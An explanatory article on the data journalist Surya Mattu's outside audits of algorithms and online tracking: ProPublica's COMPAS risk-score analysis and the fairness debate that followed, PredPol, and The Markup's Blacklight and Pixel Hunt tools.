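# Surya Mattu's investigations of algorithms and online surveillance

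## Surya Mattu's career and views on accountability

Surya Mattu is an engineer, data journalist and artist in Brooklyn who investigates software that companies keep closed to outsiders, such as programs that score criminal defendants, choose what appears in a Facebook feed, or notify an advertising company that someone has visited a hospital's website. He works without the companies' cooperation and nearly always on a team. The best-known results are ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and Blacklight, a free scanner that lists a website's trackers, which are pieces of code that send information about the visitor to another company.

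Software of this kind can affect whether someone goes to jail, hears about an apartment or passes the first screening for a job. The people it affects usually cannot find out how it treated them. Over a decade, Mattu's projects have in effect tested how much outsiders can find out on their behalf.

### Career

Mattu earned a master's degree in electronics and communication engineering from the University of Nottingham in 2010. In 2014 he completed a second master's at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where students combine technology with art. Krakow gives these dates in *The Inception of CITP's Digital Witness Lab*, a retrospective that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published in February 2025.

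Mattu moved into journalism by accident. For his New York thesis, he built a tool that detected the names of Wi-Fi networks a device had joined before. Most people did not know their devices were sending this information. One day the tool picked up a device that had joined the networks at a recent technology conference and at the writer Cory Doctorow's home. Mattu thought the device was his adviser's and wrote to say hello. It belonged to the adviser's partner, danah boyd, who was then starting the Data & Society Research Institute and invited him to apply for a fellowship. Through boyd he met Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Mattu told this story in *Surya Mattu*, a 2025 interview by Waller, an artist who has worked with him on several projects.

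Mattu was a contributing researcher at ProPublica. Data & Society's page *Surya Mattu* lists work from those years that includes a piece with Lauren Kirchner on Uber's surge prices (October 2015), the COMPAS investigation (May 2016), a study with Angwin of how Amazon steers shoppers (September 2016) and an analysis of insurance premiums in four states with Angwin, Kirchner and Jeff Larson (April 2017). The team behind the *Machine Bias* series, which grew out of the COMPAS work, was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in Explanatory Reporting. Mattu then became the data reporter on Gizmodo's Special Projects Desk, where he and Kashmir Hill made *The House That Spied on Me* (2018), about a home full of internet-connected devices. He next spent about four years at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, where he built Blacklight and led Citizen Browser, which paid people to share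 what Facebook showed them. He left in August 2022, according to his old staff page at The Markup, *Surya Mattu*.

That November he and Micha Gorelick, a technologist and data journalist who had worked with him on Citizen Browser, launched the Digital Witness Lab at CITP. Engineers would build tools to collect data from social media platforms, and journalists who could not build such tools themselves would use the data in their reporting. The lab's first project, WhatsApp Watch, monitored public WhatsApp groups, starting in India and Brazil. The Brown Institute's *WhatsApp Watch team members launch the Digital Witness Lab* says these countries were chosen because the app is very popular in places like them and large technology companies have a reputation for lax oversight there. The institute, which supports work that combines journalism and technology, paid for the project with one of its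 Magic Grants.

The lab also did forensic work. In early 2023, it helped Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, trace how a YouTube video had contributed to hostility toward Gauri Lankesh, an Indian journalist whom gunmen killed in 2017 (CITP, 2023).

By February 2025 Mattu had moved to Bloomberg News as a senior software engineer on its data journalism engineering team. Some outdated biographies, including Data & Society's, still list him as head of the Princeton lab. In May 2026 he, Tanaz Meghjani and Dhruv Mehrotra published an investigation of trackers on state health insurance websites.

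### Testing a system from the outside

An outside audit tests a system without access to its code or internal data. Mattu explained why he works this way in the interview that CITP published for the lab's launch on November 7, 2022. He said that the decisions happen inside proprietary software and that no regulation requires companies to reveal how their systems work or what results they produce at scale. A company could settle most questions about its product by opening its records, but companies seldom do, so auditors have to work from a system's inputs and outputs.

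Angwin and Mattu's Amazon study examined whether the company's shopping algorithm directed customers toward goods from Amazon and its affiliated sellers even when others on the site charged much less. A tester can check this without access to the algorithm by looking up many products and comparing the price from the seller Amazon puts forward with the other offers. This can reveal a pattern, but not why it exists or whether anyone at the company intended it. The same limit applies to nearly everything Mattu has worked on.

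Mattu has said that his evidence comes from public records requests, "programmatic data collection" and crowdsourced data donations, and that most projects combine them. The COMPAS team relied on public records requests. Courts and sheriffs are public bodies, so reporters can ask them for scores and criminal histories that the tool's vendor would not hand over. Programmatic collection means writing software that visits a website or joins a service and records what happens. Blacklight, for example, records the traffic between a web page and the companies tracking its visitors. Donations come from people who agree to share what their own accounts show them, as the members of Citizen Browser's panel did. WhatsApp Watch used both donations and programmatic collection.

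These methods have different limits. Records are available only if an agency kept them and the law lets the public see them. A scanner can detect data leaving a page, but not what the receiving company then does with it. Volunteers may not resemble other users, so findings about them may not apply to users in general.

Because an outside audit rests on inference, Mattu's newsrooms routinely published their methods with their stories: how they collected the data, what code they ran and where the result might be wrong. The Markup has a standing series for this, *Show Your Work*, and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers post code. Mattu continued the practice at Princeton. The university's *Breaking The Black Box* (2023), the notice for a talk by Mattu, describes the lab as a builder of "independent, public, and open-source resources". Publishing this material also helps people who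 want to challenge the findings. Critics of the COMPAS analysis worked from data that ProPublica itself had released, but the release made possible a dispute that was much more useful than a bare denial from the vendor would have been.

A later Markup investigation, in which Mattu had no part, shows the same habit on a small scale. Reporters found that California's health insurance website was passing visitors' answers to LinkedIn. The Markup's *How California sent residents' personal health data to LinkedIn* (2025) includes a screenshot of the line of code that sent whether a visitor was pregnant, and gives the months in which reporters observed the data being sent. By April 21, 2025, most of the site's ad trackers were gone. Anyone who repeated the test after that would have found little, so the claim depended on what the reporters had recorded.

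### Mattu's views on harm, research and storytelling

Mattu considers ordinary advertising one of the lesser harms of data collection. He told Krakow in 2025 that he worries more about a company using data to keep certain groups from seeing housing information, or an employer using an algorithm that stops some applicants at the screening stage, than about McDonald's following someone around the internet with burger ads. He gave nearly the same examples in the 2022 launch interview, along with risk scores that penalize Black defendants more than white ones.

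The view comes from his years at ProPublica. He built a browser extension that collected the categories Facebook used to target ads at the people who installed it. The categories included "ethnic affinities", which worked as a stand-in for race, and the team showed that advertisers could use them to hide housing ads from African-American users. The same system delivers ads for burgers and apartments, but a person loses more by never seeing the ad for an apartment.

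The ranking is harder to apply to health data, because a tracker installed to measure an ad campaign can also reveal a pregnancy. Mattu seems to rank such cases among the serious ones. He gave Krakow the example of a woman who has to seek an abortion in a different state because she fears that a website is tracking her and a prosecutor will use the data.

Mattu used that example to argue that journalism moves people when it touches "their own personal experience", and that surveys don't do this. He had learned this from his student project. People he showed it to did not care about the Wi-Fi protocol, he told Waller, but they reacted strongly to seeing their own history on a screen. He thinks writing about technology often leaves people apathetic, feeling that everything is bad, that they are doing it all wrong and that nothing will help.

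This view is in some tension with the rest of his practice. One woman's story can show that a harm is possible and make readers care about it, but finding out how common the harm is requires counting cases, and the COMPAS and Citizen Browser teams spent most of their effort on that. I take Mattu's position to be about how to present a finding once the counting is done, though he does not quite put it that way.

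Mattu told Krakow that university researchers do precise, peer-reviewed work that advances their field, but that the field is "not incentivized to really focus on public impact" because a journal article counts for more than a change in policy. The lab was his attempt to do research with public impact from inside a university. He credited CITP with letting him "incubate this crazy idea" of watching WhatsApp during an Indian election.

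*Princeton's Digital Witness Lab Will Investigate How WhatsApp Misinformation Affects Elections Abroad* (Compton, November 2023) contains Mattu's most ambitious account of the purpose of his work. He wanted to spark the public imagination about algorithms as Upton Sinclair had done for slaughterhouses, and called his team "the photojournalists on the streets of algorithm city". He said that humans drive everything and that he wanted to bring culpability back to the people who create these systems. He also argued that some of the worst harms happen in countries with less regulation and scrutiny than the West, and that technology need not depend on venture capital and endless growth. He hoped people would learn to tell civic from commercial technology, just as viewers can feel the difference between *Sesame Street* and Cartoon Network.

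AI comes up in these interviews mostly in passing. Mattu told Compton that the lab would examine whether AI-generated content changed the volume of misinformation on WhatsApp. He told Waller that people who talk about artificial general intelligence and sentient machines overlook that consciousness evolved for survival. He doesn't give a view in any of the interviews on the risks of advanced AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

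### Exposure, regulators and courts

"All of my work is trying to give people a sense of agency," Mattu told Krakow. He compared this to raising a child in a conversation with Waller, saying that a habit parents impose fades sooner than one the child arrives at alone. Blacklight follows from this aim, as he was less interested in the million most popular websites than in letting people check the ones they used. Waller recalled looking up the trackers on a site her child's school used.

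Such a discovery may not give anyone power, and Sinclair is an awkward model here. His novel *The Jungle* came out in 1906, and Congress passed a meat inspection law the same year. Readers who had learned what went into sausages still could not inspect a packing plant themselves and needed the government to do it.

Mattu's Bloomberg investigation is a good test because the users could do so little to protect themselves. Bloomberg Government's *State Health Sites Send Private Data to Big Tech* (2026) summarizes its finding that almost all of the 20 state-run health insurance exchanges had advertising trackers that sent user activity to large technology companies, in some cases more of it than state officials realized. Washington State's exchange sent TikTok applicants' answers about sex and citizenship, along with some data on race that a filter had failed to catch. People who need insurance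 through their state's exchange can't switch to another that shares less data. Tech Brew's *US state health exchanges leaked customer data to Big Tech* (2026) offers readers only browser settings, a privacy extension and the option of asking the platforms to delete the data, with no promise that the request would work.

Yet several states removed trackers after Bloomberg contacted them for comment, without a regulator having to step in. Embarrassment was enough, at least for public bodies that had not understood what they were sharing and gained little from it. This suggests that exposure can work, though the reporters and officials had more power than the applicants.

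The effect of such reporting does not seem to spread far on its own. After the California story in 2025, lawmakers demanded documents from the state's exchange, and reporters found four more exchanges sharing data (CalMatters, 2025). A year later, Bloomberg still found trackers on nearly all of the exchanges. Hospitals changed more, with the share of their websites using similar trackers falling from 98% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. Tech Brew, citing Bloomberg, attributes the drop to the threat of costly litigation. Reporting probably helped bring about the lawsuits by making patients aware of the trackers, but it was the prospect of paying damages that influenced hospitals journalists had never contacted.

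The case of Facebook's housing ads supports the same conclusion. CITP (2022) credits the ProPublica project with changing how Facebook operates. But Facebook did not agree to stop discriminatory advertising until 2022, about six years after the browser extension appeared, and it did so to settle a case with the US Department of Justice.

The Federal Trade Commission barred one data company from selling location data that revealed visits to hospitals, dialysis centers and abortion clinics, but Scaturro and Zenda (2026), in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, found little to stop other companies from selling such data. Without federal protection, some states are writing their own rules. New cases continue to emerge. The Markup's *How TikTok and Google ended up with information about doctors' appointments* (2026) reported that Doctoralia, a medical booking service,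 had sent information about specialists and appointment dates to outside companies.

Waller raised this doubt with Mattu. The two had worked together on reporting about Meta's collection of financial and health data, and she said that apart from some letters from Congress and a few class actions, the company had carried on unfazed. Mattu did not dispute it. He said that he had been driven by outcomes early in his career, and had since come to accept that "even if the forest is burning, planting seeds still matters". That claim is more modest than the one about Sinclair, and it fits the phrase he used with Krakow, a *sense* of agency, in a conversation where he conceded that people can't do much about the technical world he describes to them.

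Better access to company data would help investigators. Mattu complained in 2022 that companies had no duty to disclose, and the law has since begun to change. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a way to get platform data, and a US bill reintroduced in 2023 would create a similar one. Tech Policy Press' *Want to hold tech companies accountable* describes both and argues that data access alone will not bring accountability. Outside audits would still be needed under such laws to check the data companies supply, because a company under inspection has every reason to supply it selectively.

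## Machine Bias: checking COMPAS risk scores against court records

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept its formula secret. But anyone with a defendant's score and the next two years of court records can check whether the prediction came true, and Florida's open-records laws gave reporters access to both. *Machine Bias*, published by ProPublica on May 23, 2016, and written by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Third Bit's retelling, *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026), names only Angwin and Larson.

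### Matching scores to arrests

The same four reporters explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They chose Broward County because it was large and used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people.

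To learn what those people did afterward, the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records through April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. A misspelled name or mistyped birthday could attach the wrong history to a defendant. The team checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 percent, give or take 1.8 points. This error rate seems too small to produce the racial gaps described below, though it makes every figure a little less exact.

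ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It took the time limit from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, according to which the score is meant to predict a new misdemeanor or felony in that period. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, or charges for crimes committed before the screening. It then tried to remove people it had not been able to follow for two years, and built its error tables from the remaining 7,214.

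### Two ways to count mistakes

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. This made each score a yes-or-no prediction that was either right or wrong.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
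| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23 percent. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk; these are the false negative rates. The tool's errors tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

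Among defendants with a medium or high score, however, the rearrest rates were similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. This share is called the positive predictive value. A judge could therefore take a higher-risk rating to mean roughly the same thing for either group.

ProPublica also tried counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the relative gap grew. COMPAS's separate score for violent crime performed worse overall. Only 20 percent of the people rated at higher risk went on to commit a violent offense, and the false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

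Raw rates might differ because the two groups differ in age or criminal record, so the team ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. It controlled for age, sex, number of prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again within two years. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

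That number matches the model's estimate for one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 facing a felony charge, with no prior offenses and no later arrest. Under the published coefficients, he has about an 18 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. The model implies a smaller relative gap for someone with a long record, who would probably get a higher score regardless of race.

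### Northpointe's rebuttal and the reply

In July 2016 Northpointe responded with a 37-page paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that COMPAS was fair because its scores predicted equally well for both races, and that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different score distributions. They said ProPublica had neglected the base rate (the share of each whole group that reoffended), inflated the false positives by grouping medium scores with high ones, and misspecified its regression. Northpointe now trades as Equivant, whose *Response to ProPublica* still maintains that such mistakes by ProPublica "led to a false conclusion of racial bias".

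Mattu is not credited on ProPublica's main reply, *ProPublica Responds to Company's Critique of Machine Bias Story* (Angwin and Larson, 2016). ProPublica granted that more Black defendants should be expected in the higher-risk group, because more of them were rearrested. But COMPAS overpredicted rearrest among Black defendants, putting 59 percent in that group when 51 percent were rearrested, and underpredicted it among white defendants, putting 35 percent there when 39 percent were rearrested. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

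ProPublica's second reply, *Technical Response to Northpointe*, addressed the statistics point by point. It was persuasive on the cutoff, because Northpointe's preferred cutoff made the disparity larger. ProPublica also admitted that one data file had a few overlapping time intervals, too few to matter.

Each reply, however, contains a slip about the quantities in dispute. The main reply describes 45 and 23 percent as the shares of higher-risk Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. They are actually the shares of defendants not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among those rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so that gap runs the other way. The technical reply claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own figures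 were 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants. ProPublica had found that a higher score raised the odds of rearrest more for white defendants, by a factor of 2.23 against 1.61. White defendants started from lower odds, and even with a higher score their odds remained below those of Black defendants with one.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how the two sets of figures fit together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, started from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

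FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows arithmetically from the definitions of these terms, as the counts for Black defendants show. Police rearrested 1,901 of them, and COMPAS had flagged 72 percent of those, or 1,369. These correct flags were 63 percent of all flags, and the other 805 were wrong. The 805 people wrongly flagged were 45 percent of the 1,795 who were not rearrested, which is the false positive rate.

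With the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, COMPAS would have flagged about 696 of the 966 white defendants who were rearrested. It would also have wrongly flagged about 409 of the 1,488 who were not, for a false positive rate of about 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. That remaining gap is due to the base rate of rearrest, which was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the base rates if a score must mean the same thing for everybody. The rest arises because COMPAS actually flagged fewer white defendants than in this scenario, both correctly and incorrectly.

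The gap may still be harmful, and it may have been avoidable. According to Chouldechova, if the tool lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping the predictive values equal, it would miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each race. Even a small difference in predictive values allows many more combinations of error rates.

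Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cutoff. They considered three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk reoffend. The average score of people who go on to reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. They can approximately hold only if the rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict.

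Kleinberg and his co-authors said they were not recommending a way to settle it. The answer depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova modeled a rule that gives higher-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences for the two races then differ by the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the longest and shortest sentences. If a high score meant jail and a low one meant release, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would be nearly twice as likely to be jailed as white defendants who would not reoffend. If a high score led to a place in a support program, being wrongly flagged might do little harm, and the people the tool missed would have more reason to complain.

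Northpointe had dismissed these error rates as having "no practical use to a practitioner". The objection has some merit, because a judge sees only the score and doesn't know who will reoffend. But the error rates still matter to defendants, who have to live with a mistake whether or not the judge could have spotted it.

The theorems also assume that the outcome is measured accurately. Both sides counted arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police caught Black offenders more often than white offenders, the gap between 51 and 39 percent would overstate the difference in behavior. Predictive values that look equal for arrests would then be unequal for crime. The identity holds for any outcome, so it can't be used to decide whether arrests were the right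 one to count.

### A mistake in the two-year data

Researchers used ProPublica's published file for years as a standard test of fairness methods before anyone pointed out a fairly basic error in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed it by plotting defendants' screening dates. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so defendants screened after April 1, 2014 could not have been followed for two full years. ProPublica dropped them if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did.

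This wrongly left 998 people in the file, all of them reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall two-year base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

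ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate uses only people who were not rearrested, and the mistake did not affect them. The false negative rate barely changed because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. But the correction makes COMPAS appear less useful. In the corrected data, 48 percent of all defendants rated medium or high had no new arrest within two years, compared with 39 percent in ProPublica's file.

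The base-rate explanation also holds with Barenstein's numbers. If white defendants are given the Black group's predictive value and false negative rate, as in the earlier exercise, their false positive rate is about 26 percent, still well below 45 percent. Northpointe used the same file in its rebuttal and also missed the error.

### Age as a rival explanation

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, then at Duke University, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), they argued that COMPAS depends heavily on age. Younger people are arrested again more often, and the Black defendants in the Broward data were younger, with a median age at screening of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. A tool given no information about race could produce a racial gap for this reason alone.

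To test the idea, they tried to rebuild part of the secret formula. They plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These minimum scores formed a curve, although Northpointe's guide described a straight-line relationship. They subtracted the curve from everyone's score and used several machine-learning methods to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but they could not confirm this because they lacked many of the answers to the 137-item questionnaire behind the scores.

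Their criticism of ProPublica is less secure. They say its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table puts defendants into three bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker objection still applies, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 fall in the same band, so some of the effect of age could show up as an effect of race. Chouldechova's regression did use a straight line for age. Among people who were not rearrested, she found that Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher score, falling to about 1.7 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the type of charge. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference would persist if age were modeled better.

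Rudin and her colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS's gaps are roughly twice as large, so age alone doesn't account for them. However, the researchers say that a simple model using age and prior offenses is as unequal as COMPAS. The false positive gap is therefore poor evidence that COMPAS uses race or a substitute for it, but it is still good evidence that the tool wrongly predicts new arrests more often for Black defendants.

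Rudin's team considered secrecy the bigger problem. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the wrong entry on his form, but couldn't show that it had affected his score because nobody outside the company knew the formula. An audit of error rates across thousands of people would not have helped him much. The team argued that simple published models predict about as well, so courts gain no accuracy by using a secret one.

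### From people to places: PredPol

Mattu worked with police data again at The Markup, as one of seven reporters on a joint investigation with Gizmodo of PredPol, software that tells police where and when to expect crime. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) used predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server. The team kept 5.9 million of them, sent to 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021, and compared the targeted places with census data on the people living there (The Markup, 2021). In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. The company objected that the reports had been "found on the internet" and were incomplete, but it did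 not dispute that they were authentic, according to Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021). Its chief executive said the software followed crimes reported by victims and sent police to the neighborhoods most at risk. The 2021 analysis could not really test that claim, because an accurate forecast could produce the same map if crime was concentrated in those places. With COMPAS, the reporters could look up what each person did after being scored. They could not tell how police had acted on PredPol's predictions, because nearly every department refused to release those records. Checking the software's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with later crime reports. The Markup did this for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2023, after Mattu had left, and its *Prediction* series puts the software's success rate there at less than 1 percent.

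## Blacklight and Pixel Hunt: recording what websites collect

Websites don't publish a record of the data they collect about visitors. But the data travels over a network, so anyone who controls the visitor's device or connection can record it as it leaves. Mattu first did this in a single apartment and later across the web.

In December 2017, Kashmir Hill filled a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco with internet-connected devices, including an Amazon Echo speaker, a television, a coffee maker and a toothbrush. Mattu turned a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, into a Wi-Fi router for them. For two months he logged when the devices contacted outside servers, so he could see what Hill's internet provider could see. He and Hill agreed not to break any encryption.

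Most of the devices encrypted their traffic, so Mattu could see how much data they sent, when and to whom, but not the contents. Gizmodo's *The House That Spied on Me* shows that this was enough to reveal some of the family's routines. The Echo usually began playing Spotify between 6 and 8 a.m., when the family got up, and soothing sounds between 6 and 8 p.m., when Hill's one-year-old went to bed. The toothbrush produced a recognizable signal whenever Hill used it. Hulu did not encrypt its streams, so Mattu could read the names of the shows. The television was also sending those names to two audience-tracking services.

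One day in January, while Hill was away, the coffee maker contacted its servers more than 2,000 times instead of the usual few. Mattu and Hill could not tell why from the traffic alone, so they asked the manufacturer, whose contractor said a server had been down.

### How Blacklight works

Mattu and Angwin, The Markup's founder, wanted a tool that would instantly show the trackers on any website. Mattu led the 18 months of work on it, according to The Markup's *What They Know Now* (2020). The tool, Blacklight, went online on September 22, 2020.

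When a user enters a web address, Blacklight opens a headless browser (one that runs without a window) on an Amazon cloud server. The browser has a fresh profile, so no old cookies affect the result. It visits the site's home page and one other page chosen at random, while Blacklight logs what the scripts on those pages do and every request they send to a server.

The Markup's *How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* describes seven tests that the tool runs on these logs. They check for third-party cookies, which let an outside company recognize the same browser on different sites; requests to known ad trackers; session recorders, which capture a visitor's mouse movements, clicks and typing; a Google Analytics feature for advertising to past visitors; key logging; canvas fingerprinting; and the Meta Pixel.

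Key logging means collecting what people type into a form before they submit it. To detect it, Blacklight fills every input field with invented details, including the name Idaaaa Tarbell and a credit card number, without submitting them. If that text appears in an outgoing request, something on the page has captured it. The tool also searches for four encoded or hashed versions of the text, in case a script scrambled it before sending it.

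Canvas fingerprinting can identify a device even if its owner blocks all cookies. A script makes the browser draw text and shapes, usually out of sight, and reads the picture back. Devices draw fonts and edges slightly differently, so the picture can serve as an identifier. Some scripts draw for innocent reasons, and Blacklight uses four rules to exclude them:

- The canvas must be at least 16 pixels high and wide.
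- The script must write at least 10 distinct characters on it.
- The script must not call the functions save, restore or addEventListener.
- The script must read back an image of at least 16 by 16 pixels.

Blacklight shows the user the captured picture as a further check. It uses a simpler test for the Meta Pixel, looking for requests to Facebook that contain data in the format Meta's documentation describes.

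Blacklight adapted its way of monitoring scripts from OpenWPM, open-source software that Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar, Dillon Reisman and Arvind Narayanan had built at Princeton to measure web privacy. Blacklight's canvas rules and list of session recorders came from Princeton studies. The tool's main contribution was to let people who couldn't program run such tests themselves, in keeping with Mattu's aim of giving readers some agency.

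### What the 2020 survey found

In 2020, The Markup ran the 100,000 most popular websites through Blacklight and got results for 81,617. Of those, 74 percent loaded Google tracking technology and 33 percent loaded Facebook's. Fifteen percent loaded scripts from known session recorders, 6 percent used canvas fingerprinting and 4 percent logged keystrokes. Only 13 percent loaded no third-party cookies or tracking requests. The Google figure is broad because it counts any request to one of seven Google domains. The session recorder figure counts sites that loaded the scripts, though the companies behind the scripts typically record only a sample of visits.

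A website can detect that Blacklight is visiting from Amazon's cloud, where many bots also run, and might respond with extra fingerprinting to identify bots. To measure the effect, the team rescanned a random sample of 1,000 sites from its cloud scans, this time using a home connection in New York.

| | Home connection | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas fingerprinting | 8% | 10% |
| Session recording | 18% | 19% |
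| Key logging | 4% | 6% |
| Median third-party cookies | 4 | 5 |
| Median third-party trackers | 7 | 8 |

All five figures were a little higher when measured from the cloud, so the survey may slightly overstate what people encounter at home. But it covered only two pages of each site and would have missed trackers on other pages.

A Blacklight scan doesn't show why a site uses a technique. A shop may fingerprint devices to prevent fraud, and a search box has to read keystrokes to suggest the rest of a word. The simulated visitor doesn't behave like a person, so a site may treat it differently. It also never logs in, so it can't check pages inside bank accounts or patient portals. The Markup recommends treating a scan as a first inspection that needs follow-up before anyone makes a definite accusation.

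Users had run more than 10 million Blacklight scans by May 2023, when The Markup listed some of the results. Human Rights Watch had used the tool to investigate children's educational technology, and ProPublica had used it to find trackers on the sites of online pharmacies that sell abortion medication.

The tests need regular maintenance because trackers change, so anyone comparing results from different years has to check whether differences come from the websites or from updates to the tool. The Markup's *Blacklight Updated With New Tracking Info and Caching Options* (2024) announced a newer list of trackers and asked people with long-running research projects to take note. Blacklight Query, a version for scanning sites in batches, followed in October 2024. In July 2025 The Markup updated the tool so it would still detect Google Analytics accurately. The Markup's *Blacklight, our privacy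 inspector tool, now tracks X and TikTok pixels* (2026) reported a total of more than 18 million scans.

### What the pixel sends

Blacklight had found the Meta Pixel on 30 percent of popular sites, but it couldn't show what the pixel sent when real people logged in and filled out forms. In January 2022 The Markup, which had already used a panel for Citizen Browser, launched Pixel Hunt with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, whose Rally platform let people donate their browsing data to research. Volunteers installed a Firefox add-on that recorded what the pixel sent to Meta as they browsed.

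By April 25, 2022, the study had 5,447 participants and had recorded 2,635,130 events, each a packet of data from the pixel, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector*. More than three-quarters of the events were of three types that the pixel sends by default. PageView records that someone opened a page, and Microdata carries the page's title and description. SubscribedButtonClick covers form submissions and clicks on some links and all kinds of buttons, not just "subscribe" buttons.

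Owners can add events from Meta's standard list, such as a purchase or a donation. They can also define custom events, which made up 14.5 percent of the total and included 5,520 different kinds. Some reported how far a visitor had scrolled or whether they had reset a password. The default events matter most for deciding who is to blame, because an owner could send Meta the text of a sensitive button without choosing to.

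Meta can often link an event to a Facebook account through a cookie in the visitor's browser. When the browser blocks the cookie or the visitor has logged out of Facebook, Meta can instead use a feature called Advanced Matching. It sends Meta personal details that the site knows or the visitor enters in a form, such as a name, email address or date of birth. In the automatic version, the pixel searches the page for these details.

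The pixel first hashes the details, using a formula called SHA-256 that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Nobody can simply run the formula backward, but the same email address always produces the same string. Meta has its users' email addresses, so it can hash them and look for a match. Hashing also gives only limited protection against strangers, who can hash long lists of likely names and phone numbers and compare the results.

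The volunteers all used Firefox on a desktop computer, and 79 percent of those who gave their gender were men. Eighty percent of participants had come across the pixel, but the sample was skewed, so that figure can't be applied to Americans in general. The skew matters much less for showing that a particular site sends a particular kind of data, since one volunteer's record is enough.

Some data never reached the study. Ad blockers stop the pixel from sending anything, and the team could not tell which volunteers used them. Websites can also send data to Meta from their own servers, through a service called the Conversions API. This traffic doesn't pass through the visitor's browser, so neither Pixel Hunt nor Blacklight can detect it. A site that has removed its pixel could still be sharing the same data this way.

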